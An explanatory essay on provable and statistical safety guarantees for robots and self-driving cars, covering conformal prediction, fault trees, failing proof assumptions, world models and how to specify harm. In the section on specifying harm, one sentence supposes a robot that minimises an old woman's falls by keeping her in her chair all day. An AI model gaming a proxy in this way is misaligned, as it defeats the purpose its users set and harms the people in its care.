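*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys how engineers can use the method to design controllers, predict failures during operation and check a whole machine. For example, a delivery robot's maker could measure how close the robot comes to a person in each of 99 test deliveries. If the smallest of these distances is 40 centimetres, there is at least a 99% probability that the robot will stay that far or farther from everyone on its next delivery.

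Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the examples, including the new one, would not change their joint probabilities. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it the fundamental property that the method requires. Independent examples from the same distribution have it. Distribution shift breaks it, and the calibration itself can cause such a shift. Once the robot relies on 60-centimetre circles, it drives closer to people, and they may start to move differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with surroundings that react to the robot, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with surroundings that change. Both use robust versions of conformal prediction, which generally allow for a limited amount of change, but someone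 still has to justify the limit.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B is right 90% of the time. Similarly, if 1% of the robot's pedestrians are running children, its circles could contain every adult and miss every running child, and the 99% guarantee would still be true. In general, no method can guarantee at least 99% coverage for each individual case. The maker can calibrate separately for running children, but the robot then has to recognise them, and the maker has to record enough of them. At an error rate of 1%, the maker needs recordings of at least 99 running children, which means recording about 10,000 pedestrians in all.

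Very low error rates need far more data. With K examples and an error rate of δ, the radius is the error whose rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this rank is greater than K, no recorded error has it, and the theorem gives only an infinite circle. The radius is finite only if K is at least 1/δ − 1:

| Error rate δ | Fewest examples for a finite circle |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 999,999 |

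If the robot meets 100 pedestrians an hour, collecting 999,999 examples takes 10,000 hours, the length of its whole test record. The radius would then be the largest error among those examples. One child who suddenly turned and ran could make the radius wider than the 2 metres that the original proof allows, and the maker would have gained nothing.

The error rate in the theorem is also an average over all the calibration sets that the maker might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which typically gives a true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. The spread matters more when the target error rate is one in a million. By their formula, a maker with 999,999 examples has about a 37% chance of a true error rate above that target. To be 95% confident that the rate is below it, the maker needs about three million examples, in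 line with the 3/n bound, and has to use the largest error among them.

The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time. A robot that makes ten predictions a second with an error rate of 1% makes an error about once every ten seconds, although most of these errors won't lead to a collision. The maker can get a guarantee for a whole delivery by calibrating with the largest error in each delivery, but then each delivery counts as only one calibration example.

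### Fault trees and common causes

Engineers can estimate very small probabilities of harm with less testing by measuring the parts of a machine separately and combining the results in a fault tree. The tree has the harm at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the harm, engineers add their probabilities. The sum never understates the chance that at least one of them happens, even if the failures are related. If the harm requires several failures together, as with the robot's camera and laser scanner, engineers multiply the probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent.

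If each of these two devices misses a person once in 10,000 encounters, multiplying the probabilities gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both miss. By the 3/n rule, confirming that figure directly takes 300 million encounters, but confirming the rate for each device takes only 30,000.

Now suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each device's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as fog or a fault in a shared power supply. The probability that a common cause disables both is then 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining 95% of failures are independent and add only (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that both fail is therefore about one in 200,000, or 500 times the original estimate. A third sensor wouldn't help if the same causes disabled it too.

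A maker who knows nothing about common causes of failure can claim only a one in 10,000 chance that both devices fail together, since that can't happen more often than either device fails alone. The same test results therefore support a claim of one in 10,000, one in 200,000 or one in 100 million, depending on what the maker can show about common causes.

Showing independence by counting failures takes a very large number of encounters. Even if only 0.01% of failures have a common cause, the joint probability doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁸. To confirm a share that small, the maker would have to observe about 30,000 camera failures and find that the scanner worked every time. At one failure per 10,000 encounters, that takes 300 million encounters, as many as the direct test. Design and deliberate experiments are more practical. The maker can give each device its own power supply, drive the robot through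 artificial fog and spray mud on both lenses. These measures deal with the common causes that engineers have thought of.

### One robot, a fleet and a year

The table shows what these guarantees mean for an operator with 1,000 robots, each working 3,000 hours and making 10,000 deliveries a year. It assumes that the conditions of each guarantee hold all year.

| Guarantee | What the operator can claim for one robot | What the operator can claim for 1,000 robots |
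|---|---|---|
| Proof for all modelled cases | No collisions of the kind in the specification | The same |
| Sound bound of one collision in 10 million hours | At most a 0.03% chance of a collision | At most 0.3 collisions on average |
| Statistical bound of one collision in 3,300 hours | At most 0.9 collisions on average, with 95% confidence | At most 900 on average, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal prediction with an error rate of one in a million deliveries | At most a 1% chance of any delivery with a prediction error outside the limit | At most 10 such deliveries on average |
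| Converging estimate | A current best estimate, with no limit on its error | The same |
| Test score | How the robot did in the tests, and how that compares with other robots | The same |

Only the proof gives the fleet the same assurance it gives a single robot, but its assumptions must hold for every robot on every street, so a larger fleet gives them more chances to fail. The statistical bound had some value for one robot but is nearly useless for the fleet, which drives 10,000 hours in its first ten hours of work. The operator can tighten the bound as the fleet gains experience. After a year without a collision, it would be one collision per million hours.

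With conformal prediction, the operator can't calculate a number of collisions from the ten deliveries without knowing how often a prediction error leads to a collision. The operator also can't promise any particular pedestrian a one-in-a-million risk, because the errors may all involve running children.

An average also doesn't show whether failures come one at a time. A figure of 0.3 collisions a year could mean a 30% chance of one collision, or a 0.03% chance that a shared software fault makes all 1,000 robots hit someone on the same day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set its requirements as a risk curve, which limits how often harm of each size may happen in a year. A regulator could then accept one collision every three years and still reject a fleet with a 0.03% yearly chance of 1,000 collisions at once.

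## How do the assumptions behind a proof fail?

A proof covers 1,000 robots as well as one, provided that its assumptions hold on every street where they work. The delivery robot's proof makes four kinds of assumption:

- Parameters: the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
- Sensing: the sensors detect every person within 4 metres.
- Other people's behaviour: nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second.
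- Implementation: the software and hardware do what the proof describes, such as applying the brakes within 0.2 seconds.

### Parameters

The RSS formula for the safe following distance needs a lower limit on a car's own braking and an upper limit on the braking of the car ahead. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how well anyone can know these limits. (Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work.) A car brakes less well when its brakes are hot or wet, or its tyres are cold or worn. The car ahead may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres, or because its driver has strong legs.

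In the motorway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car needs a gap of about 111 metres if it can brake at 4 m/s². If it can manage only 3 m/s², its braking distance rises from 136 to 181.5 metres, and the gap it needs rises to about 157 metres. A car that kept the 111-metre gap is then about 45 metres short. In the worst case the formula allows for, it hits the stationary car ahead at √(33² − 2 × 3 × 136.1), or about 16.5 m/s (60 km/h), which is half the 33 m/s at which it began to brake. Even a 10% loss of braking leads to a collision at about 10 m/s.

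Braking can fall this much without any fault in the car. Koopman and colleagues point out that tyres use the same grip for braking and turning. Suppose the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total. By Pythagoras's theorem, a bend that takes 3 m/s² leaves 4 m/s² for braking, and a tighter bend that takes 4 m/s² leaves only 3 m/s².

Slopes have a similar effect. The hardest that a vehicle can brake on a downhill slope of angle θ is

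> g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures grip. If grip is what limits the delivery robot to 2 m/s² on flat ground, μ is about 0.2. On a slope of one in ten, its braking falls to about 1 m/s². The robot then travels 2.4 metres before it stops, and a person walking towards it covers another 4.3. Together that is 6.7 metres, but the sensors are guaranteed to detect people only within 4.

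A cautious engineer could enter the worst value for every parameter. Koopman and colleagues calculated what this would mean for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second:

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Gap if the front car brakes at up to 1 g | Gap if the front car may stop dead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 41 m | 72 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m | 370 m |
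| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m | 727 m |

If every car is 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour with gaps of 41 metres but only about 120 with gaps of 727 metres, which nobody would accept on a dry summer day.

Even 727 metres isn't the worst case. Koopman and colleagues describe a valley with ice at the bottom, where a longer gap only delays the collision. The front car slides through the valley and up the far side, then slides back down and hits the car behind, which can't stop either.

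Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, each with its own limits and proof. One might cover flat, dry roads and another roads with patches of ice. The car estimates which domain it is in and switches to a more cautious one when, for example, it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof then covers driving within each domain, and the probability of choosing the wrong one becomes part of the residual risk. This is a good way to avoid driving as if every road were icy, but the car has to detect a change in conditions before it needs to brake. They suggest it could test its brakes occasionally during the journey.

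A proof can also let a parameter vary instead of assuming it is constant. The proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* holds even if the reaction time and braking force change over time, but engineers still have to justify limits on them.

Some assumptions go unnoticed because no parameter represents them. Two years after Mobileye's researchers published RSS, Koopman and colleagues pointed out that its formula misses collisions in which both cars are still moving, as with the robotaxi and the lorry. They added a second calculation for when the rear car has better brakes. It finds the gap at the moment the two cars' speeds are equal.

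### Sensing

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared a proof with what happened on a real machine, a small racing car that drove down a corridor at up to about 2.4 m/s and turned right at the end. A neural network steered it using 21 of the 1,081 rays of a laser scanner. They wanted to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

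The verifier divided the strip into slices a few millimetres wide and calculated everywhere the car could go from each slice. For one network, each of 100 slices took more than an hour. Only about a tenth of that time went on the network. Most of the rest went on the model of the car and its scanner, because the verifier had to account for every wall that each ray might hit.

The verifier completed the proof for seven of the 12 networks. For the other five it ran out of time or crashed, which doesn't mean those networks were unsafe. Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each network in a corridor of the same dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with all of them exposed.

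| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two with a proof, first training method | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five with a proof, second training method | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The seven networks with a proof would never have crashed if the model had been right. They did about as well as the networks without a proof when the surfaces were covered, but one of the seven crashed in all ten runs when the surfaces were exposed.

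The model assumed that each ray measures the exact distance to the nearest wall. But a shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns to the scanner. The scanner then detects nothing there, and the network steers towards what looks like open space. Covering the surfaces didn't remove all of these errors. When Ivanov and colleagues made five rays disappear near the corner in simulation, the network that had crashed every time stayed safe in only 24% of runs. They couldn't train a network that withstood these errors.

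The two networks that did badly were also harder to verify, which was a warning sign. Small changes in their starting position led to very different paths, so the verifier needed slices of 2 millimetres, while 5 millimetres was enough for the other five networks. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but difficulty in verifying a network may indicate a sensitivity that also matters on the road.

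Sensing remains a weak point, as the tests of the AEGIS guard showed in 2025.

### Other people's behaviour

The RSS proof doesn't cover a car ahead that hits something and stops dead. Koopman and colleagues note that the car could also slide backwards down an icy hill, as cars and even lorries sometimes do. (RSS has a formula for approaching cars that generally covers this.)

A more ordinary problem is a driver who cuts in. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the constants are the same as in the motorway example, and the other driver moves in 30 metres ahead. The rear car keeps its speed during its one-second reaction time, then has to brake at 4 m/s² for 2.2 seconds, slowing to about 21 m/s, before the gap is safe again. For those 3.2 seconds, its passengers rely on the other driver not braking hard. The proof doesn't rule out a crash, though under RSS the other driver would be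 to blame for it.

The theorem that nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules depends even more on what other people do. In the fatal crash of September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car. RSS's first rule forbids this, so the theorem wouldn't have applied, however well the Waymo car drove.

Engineers can measure a braking rate and add a margin, but they have to choose which behaviour by strangers to allow for, because they can't measure the worst case.

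### Software and hardware

The proof also has to describe the program that really runs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each had a computer-checked proof of correctness. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
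|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A request that arrived in two pieces crashed the server |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed the program to carry out the same request twice |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 | None |

More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the proved protocols, whereas mature programs without proofs have many protocol bugs. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The bugs that the search did find were where the proved code met the rest of the system, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. One program assumed that the network delivered every message exactly once, so when an old message arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

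These were three research prototypes that ran on servers, so their numbers don't apply to robots, but a robot has the same kind of boundary. The delivery robot's guard receives its distances from a scanner through ordinary software. If that software repeats an old measurement, the guard may calculate its stopping distance from where a person was standing a second ago, even though the proof of the guard is still correct.

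Knowing where the assumptions are makes testing easier. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the boundary alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes a similar problem in programs based on a formally specified protocol. It credits the specification with preventing a great many bugs, but finds that the soundness of the finished code still depends on its programmers' assumptions.

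A proof can fail because its specification doesn't match the environment, even when that environment is a program. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* reports inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator that came with it. Attempted fixes still left many counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the environment used to train the neural controller. A specification can certainly fail to match a real street too.

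Hardware can also make a proof's assumptions false. Proofs about programs assume that a computer's memory keeps what the program stores in it. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the data in neighbouring cells changes. The attacker can do this without breaking any of the program's rules. Wear and repairs cause simpler problems. If a mechanic fits cheaper brake pads to the delivery robot, the proof no longer describes that robot, and somebody has to inspect it to discover the change.

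### World models based on physics

Engineers could rely on fewer uncertain assumptions if they could derive their models from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a very ambitious proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to do this. Each world model would come with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of basic physics, meaning that it leaves out detail without excluding anything the laws allow. Physics is incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to think current theories are completely accurate in certain conditions. The specification would then also have to require the machine to stay within those conditions.

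The amount of computation would be immense. The proposed remedy is to stack models, as scientists already do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as particles. Physics also offers shortcuts that set limits on a machine's future without simulating it. For example, a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has the energy

> E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed and x is its distance from the resting position. Without friction, E never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, the weight can never be farther than √(2E/k) from the resting position, however long it swings.

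A similar calculation gives the delivery robot's braking distance. The robot has kinetic energy ½mv², and friction on flat ground removes μmg of it for every metre the robot slides. The robot therefore stops within v²/(2μg), which is 1 metre at its top speed. The mass cancels, so a full robot stops in the same distance as an empty one. But μ, the number that failed in the motorway example, depends on the rubber, the stone and whatever lies between them. In practice engineers measure it, so the calculated braking distance still depends on experiment.

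Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The robot examples are invented.

| Level | World model | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recorded deliveries |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that generates videos of streets |
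| 2 | A learned model that proposes causal models, tested against models made by people | Software that proposes equations for braking, which engineers compare with the known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations and limits that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | A braking rate derived from the physics of rubber and stone |
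| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The software never orders a speed above 2 m/s, whatever happens around it |

Level 5 gives the most certainty because it needs no facts about the surroundings, but for the same reason it can't show that the robot won't hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues place carefully handwritten models at level 4 or 5. The delivery robot's model seems to fit level 3 better, since it relies on a measured braking rate. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow engineers to mix levels, with strong models for the machine and weaker ones for the people around it. That is sensible, but a guarantee about collisions depends on both kinds of model, so the weaker one limits how far anyone can trust the guarantee.

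### Objections to formal models

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, while any model of a real street is a rough approximation. They cite the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal tools to check that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but had no proof that the lander would land safely.

Proponents reply that a model can be correct without being exact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system might do. This works well for the robot's brakes but badly for the racing car's scanner. A sound model would have to allow for any ray detecting nothing. All 21 rays could then fail at once, leaving the network with no information about the walls, so no network could steer safely. The researchers could assume that at most five rays fail together, but they would need evidence for that limit. Overapproximation therefore works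 only where engineers can find a limit that is both true and tight enough to be useful.

Another objection is that even with perfect laws of physics, we can't predict what a machine will do next without knowing the initial conditions, meaning the present state of the machine and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and point out that we can't determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

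Proponents answer that a proof can cover a range of starting conditions, so nobody has to measure them exactly. The racing car's proof covered a range of starting positions but didn't account for shiny walls, which turned out to matter more. A range helps with quantities that engineers know they are uncertain about.

Critics also say that proponents present estimates as guarantees. Engineers usually base the probability that a bridge will collapse or a drone will crash on past results, and they call it an estimate. Proponents reply that a guarantee can itself be a limit on a probability. Suppose the delivery robot's maker calculates a limit of one collision in 10 million hours from the failure rates of the robot's parts. The calculation may be sound, but the failure rates still come from tests, so the result is no more certain than they are. The maker can fairly call the limit "guaranteed"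 only if it states the conditions next to the number.

Many proponents would also use runtime monitors to check the model during operation. Monitors are useful when a guarantee is conditional, because they check whether its conditions hold. One critic supports monitors but thinks they would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

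Still, some errors are hard for a monitor to detect. The racing car moved about 24 centimetres between scans, so on a straight stretch, a monitor could treat the sudden disappearance of a wall a metre away as a fault. At the corner, however, a ray can jump from a nearby wall to the open corridor beyond without any fault.

### Every method has assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues' more general reply is that every method relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

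The experiments support part of this, since writing down an assumption does make it easier to check. Ivanov and colleagues had written down how the scanner was supposed to work, so they could find the false assumption, change it and reproduce the crashes in simulation. Fonseca and colleagues could concentrate their tests on a few hundred lines. Neither group would have known where to look from a test record alone. But writing down an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. In both cases, somebody had already completed a proof before the researchers found the problem by running the real system or examining its code.

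Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous plan has to work in only one course of events, while a safety proof has to cover every course that might lead to harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no engineer can read or check.

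Their own bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how accurate a model has to be over n steps, where ε is the highest probability that the model is wrong at any one step. The earlier calculation covered an hour at ten steps a second. The table extends it to a year of 3,000 working hours.

| ε per step | One hour | One robot for a year | 1,000 robots for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 96.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
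| 10⁻⁹ | 99.996% | 90% | Almost 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | More than 99.99999% | 99.99% | 90% |

These are lower limits, and the true figures may be much higher. But ε has to be right for the situations this particular machine gets into. The racing car's model was accurate along most of the corridor but wrong near the corner, where the car went on every run. An average over the whole corridor would have hidden the error near the corner.

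Confirming ε by observation alone is no easier than testing the machine. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation. At 36,000 steps an hour, ε can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming this by the 3/n rule takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ steps without a model error. That is three billion hours, as long as testing the machine directly would take.

A model therefore saves testing only if engineers can check its assumptions with less effort than waiting for an error would take. For brakes, they can measure the braking rate on wet stone, on steep slopes and with worn tyres, then leave a margin below the worst result. For a scanner, they can seek out mirrors, glass and polished floors, but they have to think of them first. For pedestrians, they can record many hours of behaviour, but no margin covers everything a person might do.

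## Can safety be guaranteed in an open-ended environment?

A safety margin helps only with things that engineers know they have to allow for. An open-ended environment is one whose relevant objects, behaviours and harms nobody can list in advance. Most homes are open-ended, and most factories are not:

| | Fenced factory robot | Car on mapped roads | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The parts it handles | Mostly vehicles, people and street furniture, with an occasional mattress | Anything a family might own |
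| Behaviour of other people | Nobody is inside the fence while it moves | Mostly what traffic law allows | Sleeping, cooking, climbing, play-fighting |
| Harms | The arm hits or crushes someone | Mostly collisions | Also burns, poisoning, and falls over things it left on the floor |

Some factories replace the fence with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers the robot to stop when someone crosses it. If people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 80 centimetres beyond the arm's reach. The proof doesn't depend on what the person wanted or was carrying.

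An environment can also be more open-ended for one safety claim than for another. Nobody can list everything that might lie on a living-room floor, but nearly all of it is solid. That may be enough to prove that a slow robot won't push hard against anything, but it isn't enough to prove that the robot won't throw away somebody's hearing aid.

### Dietterich and Manheim

David Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* sketches how engineers could prove a car safe. They would start from a small operating-system core already proved free of certain bugs, add the RSS driving rules, and use ordinary reliability engineering to estimate how often the sensors fail. A neural network could do the driving, as long as simpler, proved code blocked any command that broke the rules.

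Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the machine would have to identify the limits of its own knowledge perfectly. Safety engineers traditionally work with the failure rates of parts such as brakes and landing gear. A perception system also has to report its uncertainty so that the controller can act cautiously. Dietterich considers this problem solved for things that resemble the training data. To flag anything else, the system needs an internal representation that distinguishes new things from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will have one.

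Suppose the delivery robot's software describes everyone on the pavement by height, width and speed. Someone on an electric unicycle may match a jogger on all three, so the software detects nothing unusual, even though the unicycle may turn and stop quite differently from a jogger. Adding leg movement to the description would distinguish them, but an engineer has to think of unicycles first. Dietterich's examples include toddlers, kangaroos and the new kinds of personal transport that companies keep introducing.

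The maker can use the Good–Turing estimate to work out how likely the next road user is to be of a kind it hasn't recorded. Suppose it sorts recordings of 100,000 road users into kinds, and 20 of the kinds appear exactly once. Each of those 20 road users would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99,999. The chance that the next one is of a new kind is therefore about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. The maker can't use this figure to predict what the new road users will do, and the figure goes out of date when the mix of road users changes, for example when a nearby shop starts renting out unicycles.

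Manheim accepts Dietterich's general claim but denies that it affects his own narrower claim that a car following stated rules won't cause accidents. He argues that on a shared road, safety means that a driver's behaviour doesn't cause harm, since no driver can guarantee that no harm occurs. He compares this to software security, where proving that a program has no known kind of technical flaw is worthwhile even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

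Manheim also had to qualify the narrower claim. He first wrote in his post that, if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. After another reader objected, he changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. The revised claim is close to the guarantee in RSS that the car won't be to blame.

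Dietterich and Manheim both want engineers to state their assumptions. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim renamed his post accordingly. Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

Manheim and Dietterich still disagree about whether engineers can separate the open-ended part of the problem from the rest. Manheim's plan takes the sensors' failure rate as an input, and he considers the problem of estimating such rates largely solved, except for deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for a radar whose circuits sometimes burn out. But if a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 during tests, that rate applies only to the kinds of pedestrian in the tests, and nobody knows the rate for other kinds. Manheim is right that engineers can prove a claim that is conditional on a failure rate, but Dietterich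 thinks no proof can settle whether the claim's conditions hold on a particular street.

### Specifying harm

An open-ended environment also makes the safety specification harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues include a household robot among their examples. It cleans rooms, fetches things and ensures that "no harm comes to humans". Engineers can already write part of that requirement as a formula. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, use this rule for a robot arm that works beside people:

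> For every robot part i, body part j and time t: either i and j cannot touch at time t, or E_i(t) ≤ L_ij

E_i(t) is the most kinetic energy that robot part i could bring to the contact, and L_ij is the energy above which the contact might injure body part j. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) applies a similar rule to a robot with a learned controller. If L_ij is zero, the robot must stand still whenever contact is possible.

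The arm that Thumm and colleagues tested hits things with an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms. Since kinetic energy is ½mv², each limit corresponds to a speed:

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against the chest | 1.6 joules | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt part against a hand | 0.49 joules | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 joules | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a trapped body part | 0.02 joules | 0.10 m/s |

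A precise safety rule can still be wrong. A draft international standard treated contact with a blunt robot as safe at any speed below 0.25 m/s, but Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits at that speed. For their own limits, they assume that human skin resembles the skin on animal dew claws.

The rule also leaves out most of what can go wrong in a home. A robot that obeys it could give a peanut to a child with an allergy, leave a bucket on the stairs or lock a confused grandfather out on the balcony. "Do no harm" would cover all of these, but nobody can yet write it as a formula that a verifier could use. One reason Dalrymple and colleagues give is that harm depends on facts about the world, so the world model would have to include allergies. Another is that people disagree about borderline cases, such as letting a child skip dinner.

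Engineers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but the proxy may stop tracking harm once a machine optimises for it (Goodhart's law). A robot that has to minimise an old woman's falls could keep her in her chair all day. Learning the specification from people's behaviour doesn't solve this, because different preferences can explain the same behaviour, however much data there is. For example, someone who never opens the window may dislike the cold or the noise.

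Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7, again by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The robot examples are invented.

| Level | Specification | Example for a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The maker trains it to tidy up and sells it |
| 1 | Human judges rate its behaviour by intuition | Ten people watch videos of it at work |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | "Don't hurt anyone" |
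| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | The energy limits for contact |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | "Never hand medicine to a child", where a network decides who is a child |
| 5 | Rules that an AI writes and people check part by part | Thousands of rules about stoves, stairs and cleaning products |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of physical harm |
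| 7 | Everything that people might want in every situation | Nobody has an example |

Today's robot guards are at level 3, and "do no harm" would need level 6. A higher level isn't always better for a machine that people will use soon, because the network at level 4 may mistake a small adult for a child, or the reverse. A maker can combine several specifications and can choose rules that are stricter than necessary. For example, a rule against touching food or medicine would prevent a robot from poisoning anyone with them, but would also prevent it from cooking.

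It also helps to specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead of its parts. For example, the rule that the arm never hits a face hard can be stated formally, even though there is no formal definition of the camera recognising faces. But proving the rule about the arm still requires some assumption about what the camera detects.

### Restricting the domain or allowing for every movement

The simplest way to keep a guarantee is to restrict the operational design domain until engineers can list everything relevant. For example, a household robot could work only in a locked, empty kitchen, much like a fenced factory cell. But many owners want a robot that helps while they are at home.

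Thumm and colleagues measured how much this kind of restriction reduces a robot's movement. They recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws within reach of a stationary robot arm, then simulated how the arm would have moved under different safety rules. Under a rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base, it completed only 6.8% of the movement it would have made with no safety rule.

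Their own system, SARA shield, lets the arm work close to people by allowing for every movement they could make. It assumes only that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Many times a second, it calculates everywhere each body part could be and everywhere the arm would pass if it took one more step and then braked. If the two regions overlap while the arm has too much energy, the arm skips the step and carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

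If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to take its step and brake, a hand can travel 48 centimetres in that time, so a hand just over half a metre from the arm's path doesn't slow it down. The engineer never has to predict whether someone is reaching for a screw or waving to a friend. The model of the person is a sound overapproximation as long as the hand stays within the assumed speed limit.

| Rule for the arm | Share of its movement completed |
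|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last moment that rules out contact | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, with energy limits for a trapped body part | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, with higher limits where the person can move away | 92.6% |

The last row depends on calculating whether the arm could trap a hand against the table or between two of its own parts. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher for a body part that could move away than for one that was trapped. In a trial with a real arm, the arm completed 93.7% of its movement under SARA shield and 55.9% under the rule against any contact. No collision exceeded the limits in tests with force sensors and a pendulum. A guard can therefore allow for a wide range of human behaviour and still let the machine do most of its work.

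The guarantee's conditions are easier to meet in a workshop than in a home. Sensors must locate every body part with a known maximum error, which a motion-tracking system did in the tests. The software needs a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone, and that map becomes outdated when someone moves a chair. The person must not move into the arm in a way that hurts. A hand reaching to catch a falling cup can easily exceed 1.6 m/s. If the maker allows for 4 m/s, the software must assume that a hand can travel 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the arm has to slow down far more often.

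*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal prediction instead of SARA shield's calculation of everywhere a person could be. This may give the arm more room to move, but it makes the guarantee statistical.

Neither version covers unlisted objects or harms. For example, a gentle push that satisfies every energy limit can still scald someone by spilling the hot soup they are holding.

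### Sets of models, and models that adapt

Engineers who don't trust any single world model can keep a set of them and require the guarantee to hold for every one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by proponents of the approach, recommends this when nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose engineers know only that a child will run at the robot in between one and 50 of every million deliveries. The proof then has to use whichever figure in that range gives the worst result.

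*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses how a robot could reason this way while still learning. In its example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. The robot's learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that sometimes use it. A method called safe policy improvement would keep every model that fits the data and accept a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them.

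Suppose the robot has taken the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift. By the 3/n rule, forklifts could still appear on as many as about one trip in seven. If the plan is acceptable only when forklifts appear on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without a forklift before it can adopt the plan. Until then it has to use the corridor, unless somebody puts up a camera and counts the forklifts.

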